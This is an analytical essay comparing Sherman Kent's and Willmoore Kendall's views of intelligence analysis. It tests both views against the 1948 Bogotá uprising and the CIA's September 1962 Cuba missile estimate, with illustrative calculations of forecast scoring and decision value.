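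Kent was less strict than his definition. *The Content of Intelligence* explains that he was excluding the sort of domestic knowledge used in police work, and his treatment of the Chinese famine goes well beyond describing foreigners. He wanted Clayton to know whether China's own system for distributing food was partly to blame and, if so, how to overcome its faults. Kent also asked whether, if the famine came every year, the United States should not "go about it in another way" to get the healthy, unified and democratic China it hoped for. He had identified a factor that outsiders might change and raised the possibility of a different American policy, which is what Kendall wanted analysis to do.

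When Kent stated a rule, however, he was more cautious. Analysts were to compare courses of action only when policymakers asked, and without indicating a choice. This does not really meet the objection, because a leader who doesn't suspect that alternatives exist won't ask for them. Kent also thought guidance was scarcest at the top of a peacetime government, so by his own account leaders would ask for alternatives least often where the stakes were highest. In Davis's reading, Kendall concluded that policymakers would give guidance only if analysts first offered them more than Kent would allow.

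The three-mile limit has a better defence than the one Kent gave. Estimating how the French would respond to a shipment of wheat is a different task from estimating how senators would vote on it. An agency that did both would give the president a secret staff for managing Congress, and Kendall, according to Davis, opposed the "imperial presidency". He could have had most of what he wanted if analysts studied the effects abroad of every American option and left its prospects at home to politicians, who know more about them. However, Davis says that Kendall also wanted analysts to pay attention to domestic politics.

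### Politically responsible laymen

Kendall called the question of who should read intelligence "fundamental". He thought Kent's analysts would end up as research assistants to policy planners such as George Kennan, the diplomat who ran the State Department's planning staff. He wanted their knowledge to reach "politically responsible laymen" and improve the "pictures" in their heads. Kendall was drawing on Lippmann's diagnosis in *Public Opinion* that people act on mental pictures of a world they mostly cannot see. Kent had borrowed the book's remedy, a staff of investigators kept apart from the people who act.

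This objection grew out of his political philosophy. According to The American Conservative's *Willmoore Kendall's 1787 Plan*, he used "democracy" to mean that the people's will prevailed, and held that any decision without majority approval was a minority's decision and so undemocratic. In a passage included in *Willmoore Kendall and the Deliberate Sense of the Community*, he complains that writers use "majority rule" for three different things, namely a way of voting, the theory that the numerical majority should hold power, and a form of government. In a 1939 essay on the majority principle and the "scientific elite", he argued that people can learn from science how to do things but not what to do.

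Applied to intelligence, this means that experts should explain which outcomes are within reach, and elected leaders should choose among them. If the explanation stops at Kennan's office, unelected officials decide which possibilities the leaders hear about, and a minority has made part of the decision before anyone votes. Arthur Schlesinger's criticism of the social sciences, which Ard reports, gives Kendall some support. Schlesinger argued that researchers cannot separate facts from values, because choosing which facts to study is a value judgment. If so, somebody's values will guide the research, and Kendall wanted those values to come from people the voters could remove.

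Davis thinks Kendall was recommending that intelligence serve the leaders of Congress, a position far from the mainstream in 1949. This reading relies on Kendall's general beliefs about Congress, because the phrase "politically responsible laymen" could also cover an elected president. Kent has little to say in reply on either reading. In his account, the analysts' work reaches elected members only through Clayton, an official who took his facts about China to a House committee when he was asking for the money.

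Kendall's plan has difficulties too. An analyst who looks for ways to bring about an outcome has to know which outcome the reader wants, and Congress has no settled aim until it votes. Some members might have welcomed De Gaulle, and others might have wanted to keep him out. One report could serve both groups by showing what would help him and what would hurt him, but it would have to cover much more than a report for a single leader. Davis observes that Kendall's wise men, who help make policy, sound much like the planners Kendall scorned.

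Davis also argues that an intelligence service can win the trust of Congress if it is sufficiently independent of an administration's policymaking teams, a point he says Kent largely neglected. Members would have good reason to doubt analysts who sat in the president's policy offices, whatever those analysts knew. Kendall's wish to inform Congress is therefore an argument for some of the separation Kent wanted between analysts and policymakers, though neither man presented it as one.

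### Judging a contingent prediction

Kendall's objections imply that a good report improves the leader's picture of what he can influence. This is a decision-value standard, which judges analysis by how much it improves the user's choice. An analysis can rate differently on this standard than on accuracy. In the De Gaulle example, the forecast of 30 per cent might be exactly right and still help nobody decide. An analyst who mistakenly put the chances at 10 per cent with the wheat and 50 per cent without it would do no harm, provided the true figures also justified sending it.

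A contingent prediction must still get the causes right, because if wheat makes no difference to De Gaulle, the official who sends it has wasted it. By the same reasoning, a report showing that nothing Washington does will matter can pass Kendall's test, because officials can then use the wheat elsewhere.

The analysts' estimates would be hard to check. Suppose Washington sends the wheat and De Gaulle stays out of power. The analysts had given that result an 85 per cent chance. A sceptic who thought De Gaulle had a 30 per cent chance of taking power with or without the wheat would have given it 70 per cent. The outcome favours the analysts over the sceptic only slightly, and nobody can see what would have happened without the wheat.

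One can check absolute predictions by collecting all the events to which analysts gave a 30 per cent chance and counting how many occurred. Counting works less well for contingent predictions because leaders act on them. Washington, for example, will mostly send wheat to the places where analysts said it would help. It is probably most practical to check the steps in between, such as whether the ships arrived in time and whether bread became cheaper. Kendall offers no test with his objections.

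Kendall also leaves open how to keep the analyst honest. A leader who wants to stop De Gaulle will be pleased with an analyst who finds a way to do it. Claims about influence are much harder to disprove than claims about harbour depths, so the analyst can exaggerate the leader's influence at little risk. Kent feared that analysts would slant their work for a boss, and Kendall was proposing the kind of analysis that is easiest to slant. Kendall's footnote complains only that Kent's views on *kämpfende Wissenschaft* "vary sharply from chapter to chapter". His democratic theory suggests that voters could provide a check by punishing leaders whose policies fail, but voters don't see secret reports and couldn't tell from a failed policy whether the analyst or the leader had made the mistake.

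Brown defends Kendall by arguing that politicization mostly happens after a decision, when policymakers pick out the intelligence that supports it, so involving analysts earlier might reduce the problem. He also argues that doctors and lawyers work closely with their clients and still give them unwelcome news. Kent liked the same comparison, and wrote that analysts need the guidance "any professional man must have from his client". But patients do not control their doctor's licence, and they can get a second opinion or sue. Kendall's analyst would need similar protections, beginning with someone other than the leader to decide whether he keeps his job. Kent's separate organisation was meant to provide that protection.

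## The Bogotá uprising of 1948, judged by both standards

Kendall, who had served in Bogotá during the war, mocked American analysts for being ashamed that the uprising there had surprised them. The uprising is a good case for comparing his standard with Kent's because the record includes some of the warnings and a public quarrel over who had received them.

### The killing of Gaitán

Secretary of State George Marshall was in Bogotá for the Ninth International Conference of American States, which opened on 30 March 1948. *The Bogotazo*, which Davis wrote for the CIA's journal about twenty years later, describes a country close to social revolution. A small elite had long ruled through two parties, the Conservatives and the Liberals. In the capital, prices were soaring and jobs were disappearing. In the countryside, Conservatives were intimidating Liberals with help from the army and the police.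 Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Liberal of humble origin and a spellbinding speaker, drew 100,000 people to a rally against this persecution early in 1948, and he was the favourite to become president in 1950. The Conservative government left him out of its delegation to the conference and put Laureano Gómez, the Conservative whom Liberals hated most, in charge of it.

On 9 April a man named Juan Roa Sierra shot Gaitán dead as he walked to lunch. Bystanders beat Roa to death on the spot, so he was never questioned. The Colombian police thought he was avenging a relative, whose killer Gaitán had successfully defended in court. The director of the CIA soon told Congress that the murder was purely a personal reprisal, according to Papers Past's *U.S. Forewarned Of Riots In Colombo*, a news report of the time. A later study by Scotland Yard detectives did not mention the relative. It described Roa as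 a mystic with delusions of grandeur who had asked Gaitán for a political post and received evasive answers. Davis found no strong evidence of a plot.

Crowds blamed the Conservatives. They destroyed Gómez's newspaper building and his estate, attacked churches, and gutted the main floor of the Capitol, where Marshall and the other delegates took cover. Most of the city's police favoured Gaitán, and many joined the rioters or handed over their guns. The army stayed loyal, fired into the crowds at point-blank range and regained control within a day or two. Several thousand Colombians died.

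Marshall told the press that Communists had inspired the riots, and people believed him. The Spectator's *Communists at Bogota* (1948), for example, would have treated such reports from anyone else with reserve, but accepted them from Marshall because he was on the spot and "far from being an alarmist by nature".

### Who had warned whom

The uprising became an American election issue within days. Clarence Brown, a Republican congressman, called for an investigation on 10 April. Two days later Thomas Dewey, who was seeking the Republican nomination for president, said an adequate intelligence service would have known about the Communists' plans in advance. The CIA was less than a year old, and its director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, appeared before Brown's subcommittee on 15 April.

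According to the House of Representatives' *Stenographic Transcript of Hearings Before the Special Subcommittee* (1948), Brown wanted to learn whether officials "were promptly warned that a revolution was impending in Colombia". Hillenkoetter said nobody had asked the "$64 question", whether the CIA had known of "the situation in Colombia" and told the State Department. He could answer yes to his own question much more easily than to Brown's, because an agency can know about a tense situation without expecting a revolution.

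He then read out secret reports from agents in Bogotá, written between January and March. They described Communist plans to demonstrate against the conference and obstruct it. In some, agents reported that an adviser to Gaitán wanted social revolution and was in touch with the Soviet embassy. In the most specific report, dated 23 March, the agents said they had confirmed that Communist-inspired agitators would try to humiliate Marshall and his colleagues when they arrived, with demonstrations and "possibly personal molestation".

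Hillenkoetter charged that American embassy officials had stopped this report from going to the State Department. It did reach CIA headquarters, and he could have passed it on himself. *Memorandum for the Director from Stanley G. Grogan re Bogota Incident* (Grogan, 1958), a short chronology by an assistant to a later CIA director, explains why he didn't. Hillenkoetter had first thought of taking the report to Robert Lovett, Marshall's under secretary. But the State Department's advance man in Colombia had decided, with the ambassador's agreement, that nobody should alarm Marshall unnecessarily, and Hillenkoetter let himself be talked out of it.

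After the hearing he read his testimony to reporters at dictation speed, including the secret excerpts. The State Department replied the same night with secret reports of its own. Its embassy had also warned of disorders and of attempts to molest the delegates, and Marshall had known of these warnings before he left. He had dismissed them with "salty remarks", and thought it ridiculous that twenty-one republics should let Communists or anyone else intimidate them. The department added that nobody had warned it of an assassination or a major riot. President Truman said the next day that he had been as surprised as anyone else.

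When Marshall heard about the quarrel, he ordered both sides to stop, and the subcommittee never met again. Brown apologised to Hillenkoetter privately and cleared him in public, but kept attacking the State Department. In a letter to Colombia's naval attaché, Hillenkoetter (1950) wrote that nobody had made a detailed written report on the events of 9 April. He may have been deflecting a foreign officer, but if he was being candid, the government never systematically compared its warnings with what happened.

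### How accurate the warnings were

The report of 23 March was wrong on nearly every checkable point. It concerned the delegates' arrival in late March, but they arrived safely and the conference ran for ten days without incident. Most of the rioters were Gaitán's followers. Some shouted slogans against the United States, but the rioters were looking for Gómez. Davis says the Communists had long planned to disrupt the conference but had tried nothing risky or substantial before Gaitán's murder. Afterwards they tried to spread the disorder but were too weak and unpopular to lead it.

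Hillenkoetter did better with his general claim that the CIA had known of a "possibility of violence". Violence did occur, but the claim would also have been true if the conference had passed calmly. Nobody can score a warning without knowing what event the analysts had in mind and how likely they thought it was.

The reports Hillenkoetter read out came from agents in the field, while the CIA's analysts had sent no warning. One veteran of their office remembered staff meetings at which the analysts discussed possible disorders during the conference and agreed that the Colombian government could control them. In a narrow sense they were right, because the government survived and the army regained control of the city within two days. An analyst who was asked only whether the government would fall could claim success, even though thousands of people died and a mob drove the secretary of state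 into hiding.

The analysts were much better at explaining the uprising afterwards. In their monthly review of 12 May, they concluded that the Communists had conspired against the conference and exploited the violence, but that the outbreak itself was a spontaneous reaction by Liberals to the murder of their leader. The CIA's *Colombian Rebel Broadcasts* contains some evidence for this. On 10 April, a station that identified itself with the Liberal Party accused the Conservatives of paying for the killing. A single broadcast is weak evidence, especially since Communists sometimes spoke on captured stations, but Davis thought the analysts' explanation had held up.

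Kent could have used the May review to argue for separate organisations. It contradicted what Secretary of State Marshall had told the world a month earlier, which would have been harder for analysts on his own staff to do. The blocked report also supports Kent's argument, because the people who kept it from Washington worked for the department that would have had to act on it.

A State Department official told a reporter that only "Superman and Steve Canyon combined" could have known that Roa would shoot Gaitán that afternoon. Davis agrees that the murder was unpredictable, and that the uprising was too, insofar as it depended on the murder. He adds that headquarters might have worried more about Gaitán's followers, and less about a small and timid Communist party, if it had understood Colombian politics better. Analysts didn't have to foresee the murder to report that Bogotá would probably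 erupt in violence if someone killed Gaitán.

### What Marshall could have done with a warning

By Kendall's decision-value standard, a report that cannot change what its reader does is worth nothing to that reader, however accurate it is. Marshall could have stayed at home, asked for the conference to move, or asked the Colombians for more protection. He had heard that Communists might jostle and insult him, and abandoning a conference of twenty-one countries for that reason would have been a poor decision. Another report of the same kind would hardly have changed his mind, so keeping the 23 March report from him probably made little difference.

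The warnings could even have led an official to take a bad precaution, since the obvious defence against hecklers is more police, and the police in Bogotá were largely on Gaitán's side. To keep the delegates safe, he needed to know that the army would hold back a crowd of Gaitán's supporters but the police would not. He also needed to know that much of the army was in provincial barracks, from which reinforcements arrived slowly.

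Kendall does not describe the contingent prediction that analysts should have given Marshall. One version, written with hindsight, is that order in the capital depended on how Gaitán's followers thought the government was treating them, on Gaitán's safety, and on how many reliable troops were nearby. Before agreeing to attend, Washington could have asked the Colombians to bring in troops, guard Gaitán and give him a seat in their delegation. We don't know whether they would have agreed or whether these steps would have helped. A seat in the delegation would not have stopped an assassin with a private grudge, and more soldiers on 9 April might have ended the riots sooner or might only have shot more people.

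### An invented uprising

An example with invented numbers makes the comparison exact. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of an uprising during a conference if nobody acts. The loss from an uprising would be 100, on whatever scale the official uses to combine lives, money and prestige. Bringing in troops beforehand would mean a loss of 15 on the same scale and cut the chance of an uprising to 10 per cent.

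- Without the troops, the expected cost is 0.30 × 100 = 30.
- With the troops, it is 15 + 0.10 × 100 = 25.

The official should bring in the troops. But someone who receives only the forecast of 30 per cent can work out only the first of these figures. If the troops cut the chance to 20 per cent instead of 10, the expected loss from acting would be 35, and the official should leave them in barracks. The two choices are equal when the troops cut the chance to 15 per cent. Even a perfectly accurate forecast therefore doesn't settle the choice, but a contingent report that includes the effect of the troops does.

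### Why the useful warning looks less accurate

The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30 per cent scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the uprising happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it doesn't. In the long run, forecasters get the best score by stating the true chance of each event.

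Now suppose the official believes the warning and brings in the troops. The true chance falls to 10 per cent, so the analyst who warned of 30 per cent can expect a score of

0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.13.

A second analyst thought the country was calm and forecast 10 per cent all along. That analyst can expect

0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

The second analyst misjudged the country but gets the better Brier score, because the official acted on the first analyst's warning and prevented the event it described. A manager who promoted people by their Brier scores would mistakenly choose the second analyst over the first.

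Counting false alarms leads to the same mistake. If officials receive a hundred warnings like this one and bring in troops every time, about ninety of the conferences will pass quietly. Seventy would have done so anyway (assuming that troops never provoke an uprising), and the troops will have prevented uprisings at the other twenty. Nobody can tell which twenty, so anyone who counts only outcomes will conclude that the analysts raised ninety false alarms.

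The score is easy to correct if the analyst writes a contingent report. The 30 per cent applied to a conference without troops, so it should not be compared with what happened when troops were there. The analyst also gave a figure of 10 per cent for a conference with troops, and the manager should score that figure, which earns the same 0.09 as the second analyst. Warnings that officials ignore need no such correction. Marshall went ahead with his trip, so events in Bogotá were a fair test of what the agents had told him to expect.

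### The branch nobody sees

The decision-value standard can also fail in the other direction, by giving credit for bad advice. Suppose the analysts are wrong about the troops, who cut the chance of an uprising only from 30 to 25 per cent. Acting then has an expected cost of 15 + 25 = 40, against 30 for doing nothing. Over a hundred conferences, the government would spend 1,500 on troops to prevent five uprisings that would have cost it 500. Yet three times in four there is no uprising and the official is satisfied, so analysts judged by asking officials whether the advice had helped would do very well.

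One quiet conference cannot expose the error, just as six quiet months in France could not have tested the advice on wheat. The error would probably start to show over forty similar conferences, with about four uprisings if the analysts were right and ten if they were wrong, but the United States does not hold that many in cities like Bogotá.

Even a long record would test only half the claim, since a contingent report predicts what will happen if the official acts and what will happen if he doesn't, and only one of these can be observed each time. Suppose the troops are always there and exactly one conference in ten ends in an uprising. The analysts' figure of 10 per cent is then exactly right. But the record would be the same whether the chance without troops was 30 per cent, in which case bringing them in saved 5 each time, or 10 per cent, in which case it wasted 15.

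Doctors get around this problem by withholding a treatment from some patients at random. No secretary of state would agree to decide at random whether troops stay in barracks, so the practical approach, as with the wheat, is to check the intermediate steps. An analyst who had written that the Bogotá police would side with Gaitán's followers could have cited what the police did on 9 April.

Brown argued that the State Department should have called off the conference once it had the warnings. His case depended on what would have happened if it had, which nobody could observe. Cancelling would have kept the delegates out of danger, but as far as anyone knows, Roa had no interest in the conference. He might well have shot Gaitán anyway, and the riots would have followed, though without embarrassing an American delegation.

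### Kent on warners and warnees

In 1971, four years after he retired from the CIA, Kent came back to the subject in lectures to military intelligence students. Davis published the notes. Kent divided the people involved into Warners and Warnees, and held that a warning is complete only when the Warnee "hears, believes, and acts". He joked that warning is like love because "it takes two to make it". It was enough action for the policymaker to call colleagues together to discuss the danger.

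Kent considered a warning complete only if the policymaker took it seriously, and by this test nobody completed a warning about Bogotá. The report of 23 March never reached Marshall, and he laughed off the embassy's warnings, which did. An analyst can be entirely right and still fail Kent's test, which brings Kent closer to Kendall than one might expect. But Kendall would also have wanted to know whether the policymaker had learned from the warning of anything worth doing.

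Judging analysts by whether anyone acts gives them a reason to exaggerate. Kent saw this, and noted that the way to really jolt a policymaker is to draw a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. He thought analysts seldom did this on purpose, because "It ain't honest. It ain't prudent." He worried more about a bias they might not notice. Analysts dread that something important will happen and they won't have warned of it loudly enough, so they tend to overwarn in doubtful cases.

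Another invented example shows how this hurts the reader. Suppose an analyst's superiors blame him ten times as much for a missed uprising as for a false alarm. His safest policy is to warn whenever the chance of an uprising is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. If troops cut any risk by two-thirds, as in the first example, they are worth their cost of 15 only when the chance is above 22.5 per cent. Between those two figures, the analyst protects himself by issuing a warning that the official would do better not to act on. A contingent report reduces this harm because it gives the official the actual chance and the effect of the troops, so he can decide for himself when to act.

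Kent said that policymakers know analysts overwarn, and remember the events analysts missed, such as the 1958 coup in Iraq and the Berlin Wall in 1961. Each false alarm makes them less inclined to listen. Some apparent false alarms are warnings that worked, but analysts usually can't prove it. Kent sympathised with the policymakers, who already had full-time jobs. Even a minor crisis in a small republic might have a hundred officers meeting, writing and clearing cables, and it is "a lot easier" to warn than to get ready.

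The CIA's reaction to Bogotá fits his description. Davis reports that Hillenkoetter thought the agency's record was good, but some of his staff behaved as if they had failed. One veteran spoke of a "Bogotá syndrome", an extraordinary concern with early warning and with any sign of Communist involvement. Davis concedes that the Cold War would probably have produced much the same habits without the uprising. Still, the agency seems to have come away more anxious to warn about Communists, although its agents had paid too much attention to them in Bogotá and its analysts had paid too little to Gaitán.

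Kent offered only modest remedies. He thought analysts should avoid overloading policymakers, policymakers should try not to become too hardened to warnings, and, above all, the two should talk more. Davis would go further and have them decide together which dangers to watch and which signs should trigger a warning, since officials who had helped choose the signs would be more likely to believe them. Policymakers would probably then listen to more warnings. But this would have helped less in choosing what to watch in Bogotá, where the embassy, the CIA's agents and Marshall were all thinking about Communists, and a list they drew up together might well have left out Gaitán's followers.

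## The Cuba estimate of September 1962

In September 1962, Kent's office at the CIA judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put offensive missiles in Cuba. Soviet ships had probably landed the first of them within the previous two weeks. The CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* ranks the judgment among the greatest blunders in American intelligence history. The judgment is a better test of the two views than Bogotá because the analysts recorded it with their reasons, and Kent later defended it in detail.

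### The Office of National Estimates

General Walter Bedell Smith set up the office in 1950, after North Korea's invasion of the South surprised Washington. In *Beacon and Warning*, Scoblic describes a research staff of twenty-five to thirty people under a board of senior experts. William Langer, Kent's wartime chief, ran the office first, and Kent succeeded him. Its staff drafted national intelligence estimates, which gave the combined judgment of all the intelligence agencies. The armed services, the State Department and others supplied material, argued over the draft, and could record a dissent if they disagreed. Kent encouraged their representatives to speak outside their specialities, so an Air Force officer might object to a paragraph about politics.

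Scoblic argues that Kent hoped to turn this procedure into a science of prediction. Kent compared the ideal estimate to a pyramid. Analysts laid a base of facts and reasoned upwards, testing and discarding hypotheses, until they could describe the peak or at least narrow it to a few possibilities. He also wanted them to state odds. When someone complained that this would make the CIA sound like a betting shop, he replied that he would "rather be a bookie than a goddamn poet". He once asked his colleagues what odds they attached to the phrase "serious possibility", and their answers ran from 20 to 80 per cent.

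### A build-up that looked defensive

Soviet ships began carrying arms to Cuba on an unprecedented scale in late July 1962. *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), a review for the agency's director, traces what Washington learned and when. On 29 August a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed sites for surface-to-air missiles, which shoot down aircraft and could not reach the United States. President Kennedy had already asked what it would mean if the Soviets installed missiles that could, and his request led to the estimate.

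The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. The Soviets evidently recognised that an offensive base might provoke the intervention they hoped to deter. They might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles. Medium- and intermediate-range missiles would give them a considerable military advantage, but the estimate judged a submarine base more likely and considered either step "incompatible with Soviet practice to date".

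The estimate dates from 19 September. According to a cable from the day before, the draft would go "tomorrow" to the United States Intelligence Board, which brought together the heads of the intelligence agencies. The State Department lists this cable as *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, although CIA director John McCone was its recipient. *Telegram 78480 from McCone, September 19* records the board's approval. The date of 14 September appears in Davis's edition of Kent's 1971 lecture notes, but only in words that Davis inserted.

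The analysts had no direct evidence of a Soviet decision to send the missiles. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) counted more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba in the six months before the missiles were discovered. The CIA's inspector general picked out eight that could have referred to offensive missiles. Kent thought two or three of them should have "stopped the clock", but none of these had reached Washington by 19 September. The analysts also had good reason to distrust such reports. According to Lehman, several hundred had come in before August 1960, some describing intercontinental missiles, although the Soviets had not yet sent Cuba any weapons.

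So the analysts relied on precedent. As far as American intelligence knew, the Soviet Union had never installed such missiles outside its own territory, even in Eastern Europe. It had acted cautiously in earlier crises, and Americans felt more strongly about Cuba than about almost anywhere else. Kent recalled that the pattern of Soviet policy "shouted out its negative". An earlier estimate, quoted in a State Department *Editorial Note* on threats in the Caribbean, had also judged Soviet missile bases there unlikely, because Moscow would not think them worth the risk.

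### The director disagrees

McCone had been raising the possibility of missiles since 10 August, when he told a meeting that Moscow could justify them by pointing to American missiles in Italy and Turkey. He then went on leave to the Riviera and argued by cable. On 10 September he wrote that he found it hard to explain the extensive and costly defences in Cuba unless the Soviets meant to hide something behind them, such as medium-range missiles. After reading the estimate's conclusions, he replied on 20 September that an offensive base would give Moscow a valuable "trading position" in its other disputes, and that Moscow might take unexpected risks to get it.

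Kent later put this down to intuition, and wrote in his lecture notes that unsupported intuition "doesn't make converts". That is unfair to McCone, who had given a reason for the air defences and two motives for the missiles. But his reason was weaker than it looks in hindsight. The Soviets were also supplying surface-to-air missiles to Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia, where they had no ballistic missiles to hide, so the defences in Cuba could be explained with or without ballistic missiles. McCone's best advice was to keep photographing the island, which made sense even if the missiles seemed unlikely.

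Officials were reluctant to send U-2s over Cuba. One U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory on 30 August, and another was lost over China on 8 September. At a White House meeting on 10 September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected to long flights over Cuba, and the planners had to promise that the new routes would avoid known air-defence sites, which surrounded the places where the Soviets were preparing to install the missiles.

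Lehman calculated that the first missile equipment reached San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, around 17 September, so no earlier flight could have photographed it. By about 1 October, reports from agents and refugees had led analysts to suspect the area. A U-2 photographed the missiles on 14 October.

### Kent's defence

Kent admitted in 1964 that "we came down on the wrong side", but he defended the method, which he regarded as the method of the natural sciences adapted to human affairs. The only alternatives he saw were a programmer with a computer or a return to the medicine man. He also rejected two ways of avoiding blame. An analyst could list several things the Soviets might do, which would not help anyone plan, or assume the worst every time, until his readers stopped listening or were frightened into a disastrous policy.

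Kent argued that the method works when a foreign leader is sane, consults advisers, understands his country's interests and is well informed, but fails when he makes a wild mistake. "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake," he wrote of the Soviet leader. The Americans reacted as strongly as the analysts had expected, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. Kent thought this gave the estimate a kind of "ex post facto validation".

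The analysts were right about how the United States would react, but their forecast also depended on the assumption that Khrushchev knew this. Kent should have been suspicious of that assumption, since he had told analysts in his own book to allow for foreign leaders who misjudge their own strength.

Khrushchev's decision may also have been less foolish than Kent believed. The Wilson Center's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes a secret deal in which Kennedy agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey if the Soviets removed theirs from Cuba. Only nine American officials knew of the deal, so Kent probably didn't know about it when he judged the outcome. The gamble could have ended in nuclear war, so the deal doesn't make it wise, but it does show that McCone was right about the missiles' value in a trade.

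Kent's most useful idea was to study how Soviet leaders got their information. He suspected that Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, had reported the American mood correctly, and that Soviet leaders had ignored him because they preferred stolen documents. If so, the analysts had wrongly assumed that Khrushchev's advisers worked like American ones. When critics told Kent to see the world as the Soviets did, he replied that they might as well tell a pastry cook about flour. Yet by his own account, the analysts knew little about what Khrushchev read.

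### Good reasoning and a false conclusion

The judgment was wrong by the accuracy standard, but one wrong forecast is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. In Kent's scheme "probable" meant odds of three to one, so a perfectly calibrated analyst who used the word would be wrong a quarter of the time. The Cuba estimate is harder to score because none of its five conclusions includes odds on the missiles, and a Brier score requires a numerical probability. Kent remembered the original wording as "highly unlikely", which one reader might take as one chance in five and another as one in fifty.

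Whether the office was unlucky or bad at its job depends on its other forecasts. Scoblic calls the record mixed. The office foresaw the launch of Sputnik but missed the Berlin Wall, Khrushchev's fall from power and the timing of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Abbott Smith, Kent's successor, thought a complete statistical audit impossible, and compared the estimates to the Bible, in which people can find support for almost any proposition. Even numerical estimates are hard to judge. *On the Accuracy*, a CIA article, gives the example of a forecast of 500 missiles when the true number turns out to be 510. Most readers would accept that error, but nobody had decided how large an error would make the estimate wrong. Without such rules, Kent could not show that his method usually worked, as his 1964 defence required.

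The estimate has more in its favour when judged by its tradecraft, though Lehman found faults that better work could have avoided. Kent described an assembly line of eight or more stages, each with knowledgeable reviewers. The analysts explicitly considered the possibility of missiles, explained why they doubted it, and wrote in the longer discussion behind the conclusions that it "must be examined carefully". But Lehman found that they had good evidence that arms were arriving much faster than in earlier Soviet aid programmes, and that Soviet troops were probably manning the new sites, and gave neither fact enough weight.

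The estimate also omitted a recent break with Soviet precedent. During Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands over West New Guinea that summer, six submarines with Soviet crews had gone on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command. Moscow had risked a clash with an American ally over an interest that was not vital. Lehman conceded that the danger was far smaller than in Cuba, but an argument that relied on Soviet caution should still have included this evidence against it.

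Kent insisted that his analysts had weighed the evidence with open minds, and they may well have. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, concludes that knowing about mental traps is not enough to avoid them. The eight stages of review gave less protection than one might expect from their number, because reviewers who share an assumption tend to miss the same mistakes.

### What Washington could have changed

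Kendall would have started with the outcome Washington wanted to prevent and asked what would decide it. The analysts did part of this. They wrote that a Soviet decision to send bombers, submarines or short-range missiles would "depend heavily" on whether Moscow thought it could avoid an American military reaction. In the discussion, they applied the same reasoning to longer-range missiles, writing that Moscow might like to defy the United States if it "could get away with it" but would almost certainly conclude that it couldn't. They had identified the deciding factor, but they wrote as though they knew what Moscow believed about it.

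Invented numbers show how much depended on this. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that Moscow sends the missiles if it expects Washington to tolerate them, and a 2 per cent chance if it expects a forceful reaction. Analysts who are 95 per cent sure that Moscow expects force will put the overall chance at 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 80, or about 6 per cent. If they are only 75 per cent sure, it rises to 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 80, or 21.5 per cent. An official who receives only the total cannot see that, in both cases, most of the danger comes from the possibility that Moscow has misread Washington.

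Washington could try to correct such a misreading. On 3 September Walt Rostow, a senior State Department official, asked where the United States should "draw the line". The next day Kennedy announced that "the gravest issues would arise" if offensive weapons appeared in Cuba, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the August photographs. But the first missile equipment was only days from port, and Lehman thought the Soviets must have decided by the spring to send it. The warning could have made Khrushchev turn his ships round, but it came too late to affect his original decision. Kent later guessed that during the winter the Soviets had taken America's acceptance of setbacks at the Bay of Pigs, in Berlin and in Laos as a sign of weakness. If he was right, that winter was when Kennedy most needed to hear that his own conduct might decide whether the Soviets sent missiles.

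If Moscow was arming Cuba because it feared an American attack, as the analysts' account suggested, Washington could reduce that fear by promising not to invade or by ending Mongoose, its covert campaign against Castro. It could also offer to remove the Jupiters, or fly more reconnaissance missions so that the Soviets had less hope of finishing their work in secret. These steps had drawbacks, and a promise not to invade would have been hard to defend in an election year. Kennedy had to decide whether to accept those drawbacks, but analysts could have told him what each step was likely to achieve.

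Neither the estimate's conclusions nor the passages Lehman quotes compare these options. On 31 August McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had written a paper on what different missiles would mean for the United States, and judged that nuclear missiles able to reach the country would probably be unacceptable. He was mostly working out how to react if they appeared, rather than how to stop Moscow from sending them. The CIA later produced an estimate of the likely consequences of American courses of action. *Part II Crisis*, also from the CIA, lists it under 20 October, when the missiles were already in Cuba. In September the analysts had treated American policy as fixed, which is much what Kendall had complained about, although their forecast depended on how Moscow read that policy.

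### Separation or shared thinking

Brown, who argues more broadly against keeping analysts apart from policymakers, blames that separation for the error. In his view, Khrushchev was responding to American nuclear superiority and the Jupiters in Turkey, and Kent's team was unaware of this provocation "precisely because they were so independent of the policymaking process". If he were right, people closer to policy should have seen the danger more clearly.

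Kennedy's advisers knew about the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, but according to Lehman the estimate still reflected the general state of mind in Washington. The analysts also knew about the nuclear balance. They wrote that Moscow might want missiles in Cuba to supplement its "limited number" of intercontinental ones. McCone, their own director, had mentioned the missiles in Italy and Turkey more than a month before they finished the estimate. Brown is right that they gave too little thought to how American power looked from Moscow, but they did not need to work in the White House to learn the facts.

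Kent's diagnosis was almost the opposite. In the 1971 lectures that Davis published, he used Cuba as an example of analysts and policymakers thinking too much alike. On the day an estimate appears, he told his students, everyone knows it might be wrong, but readers soon treat it as a yes or no and forget the one chance in four that it is mistaken. The worst case was what he called a "Siamese twin", an estimate that matched what its consumers already believed. He gave two other examples, the Soviet move into Egypt in 1955 and the split between Moscow and Beijing. In both, he said, the American estimate of Soviet policy had become less flexible than the policy itself.

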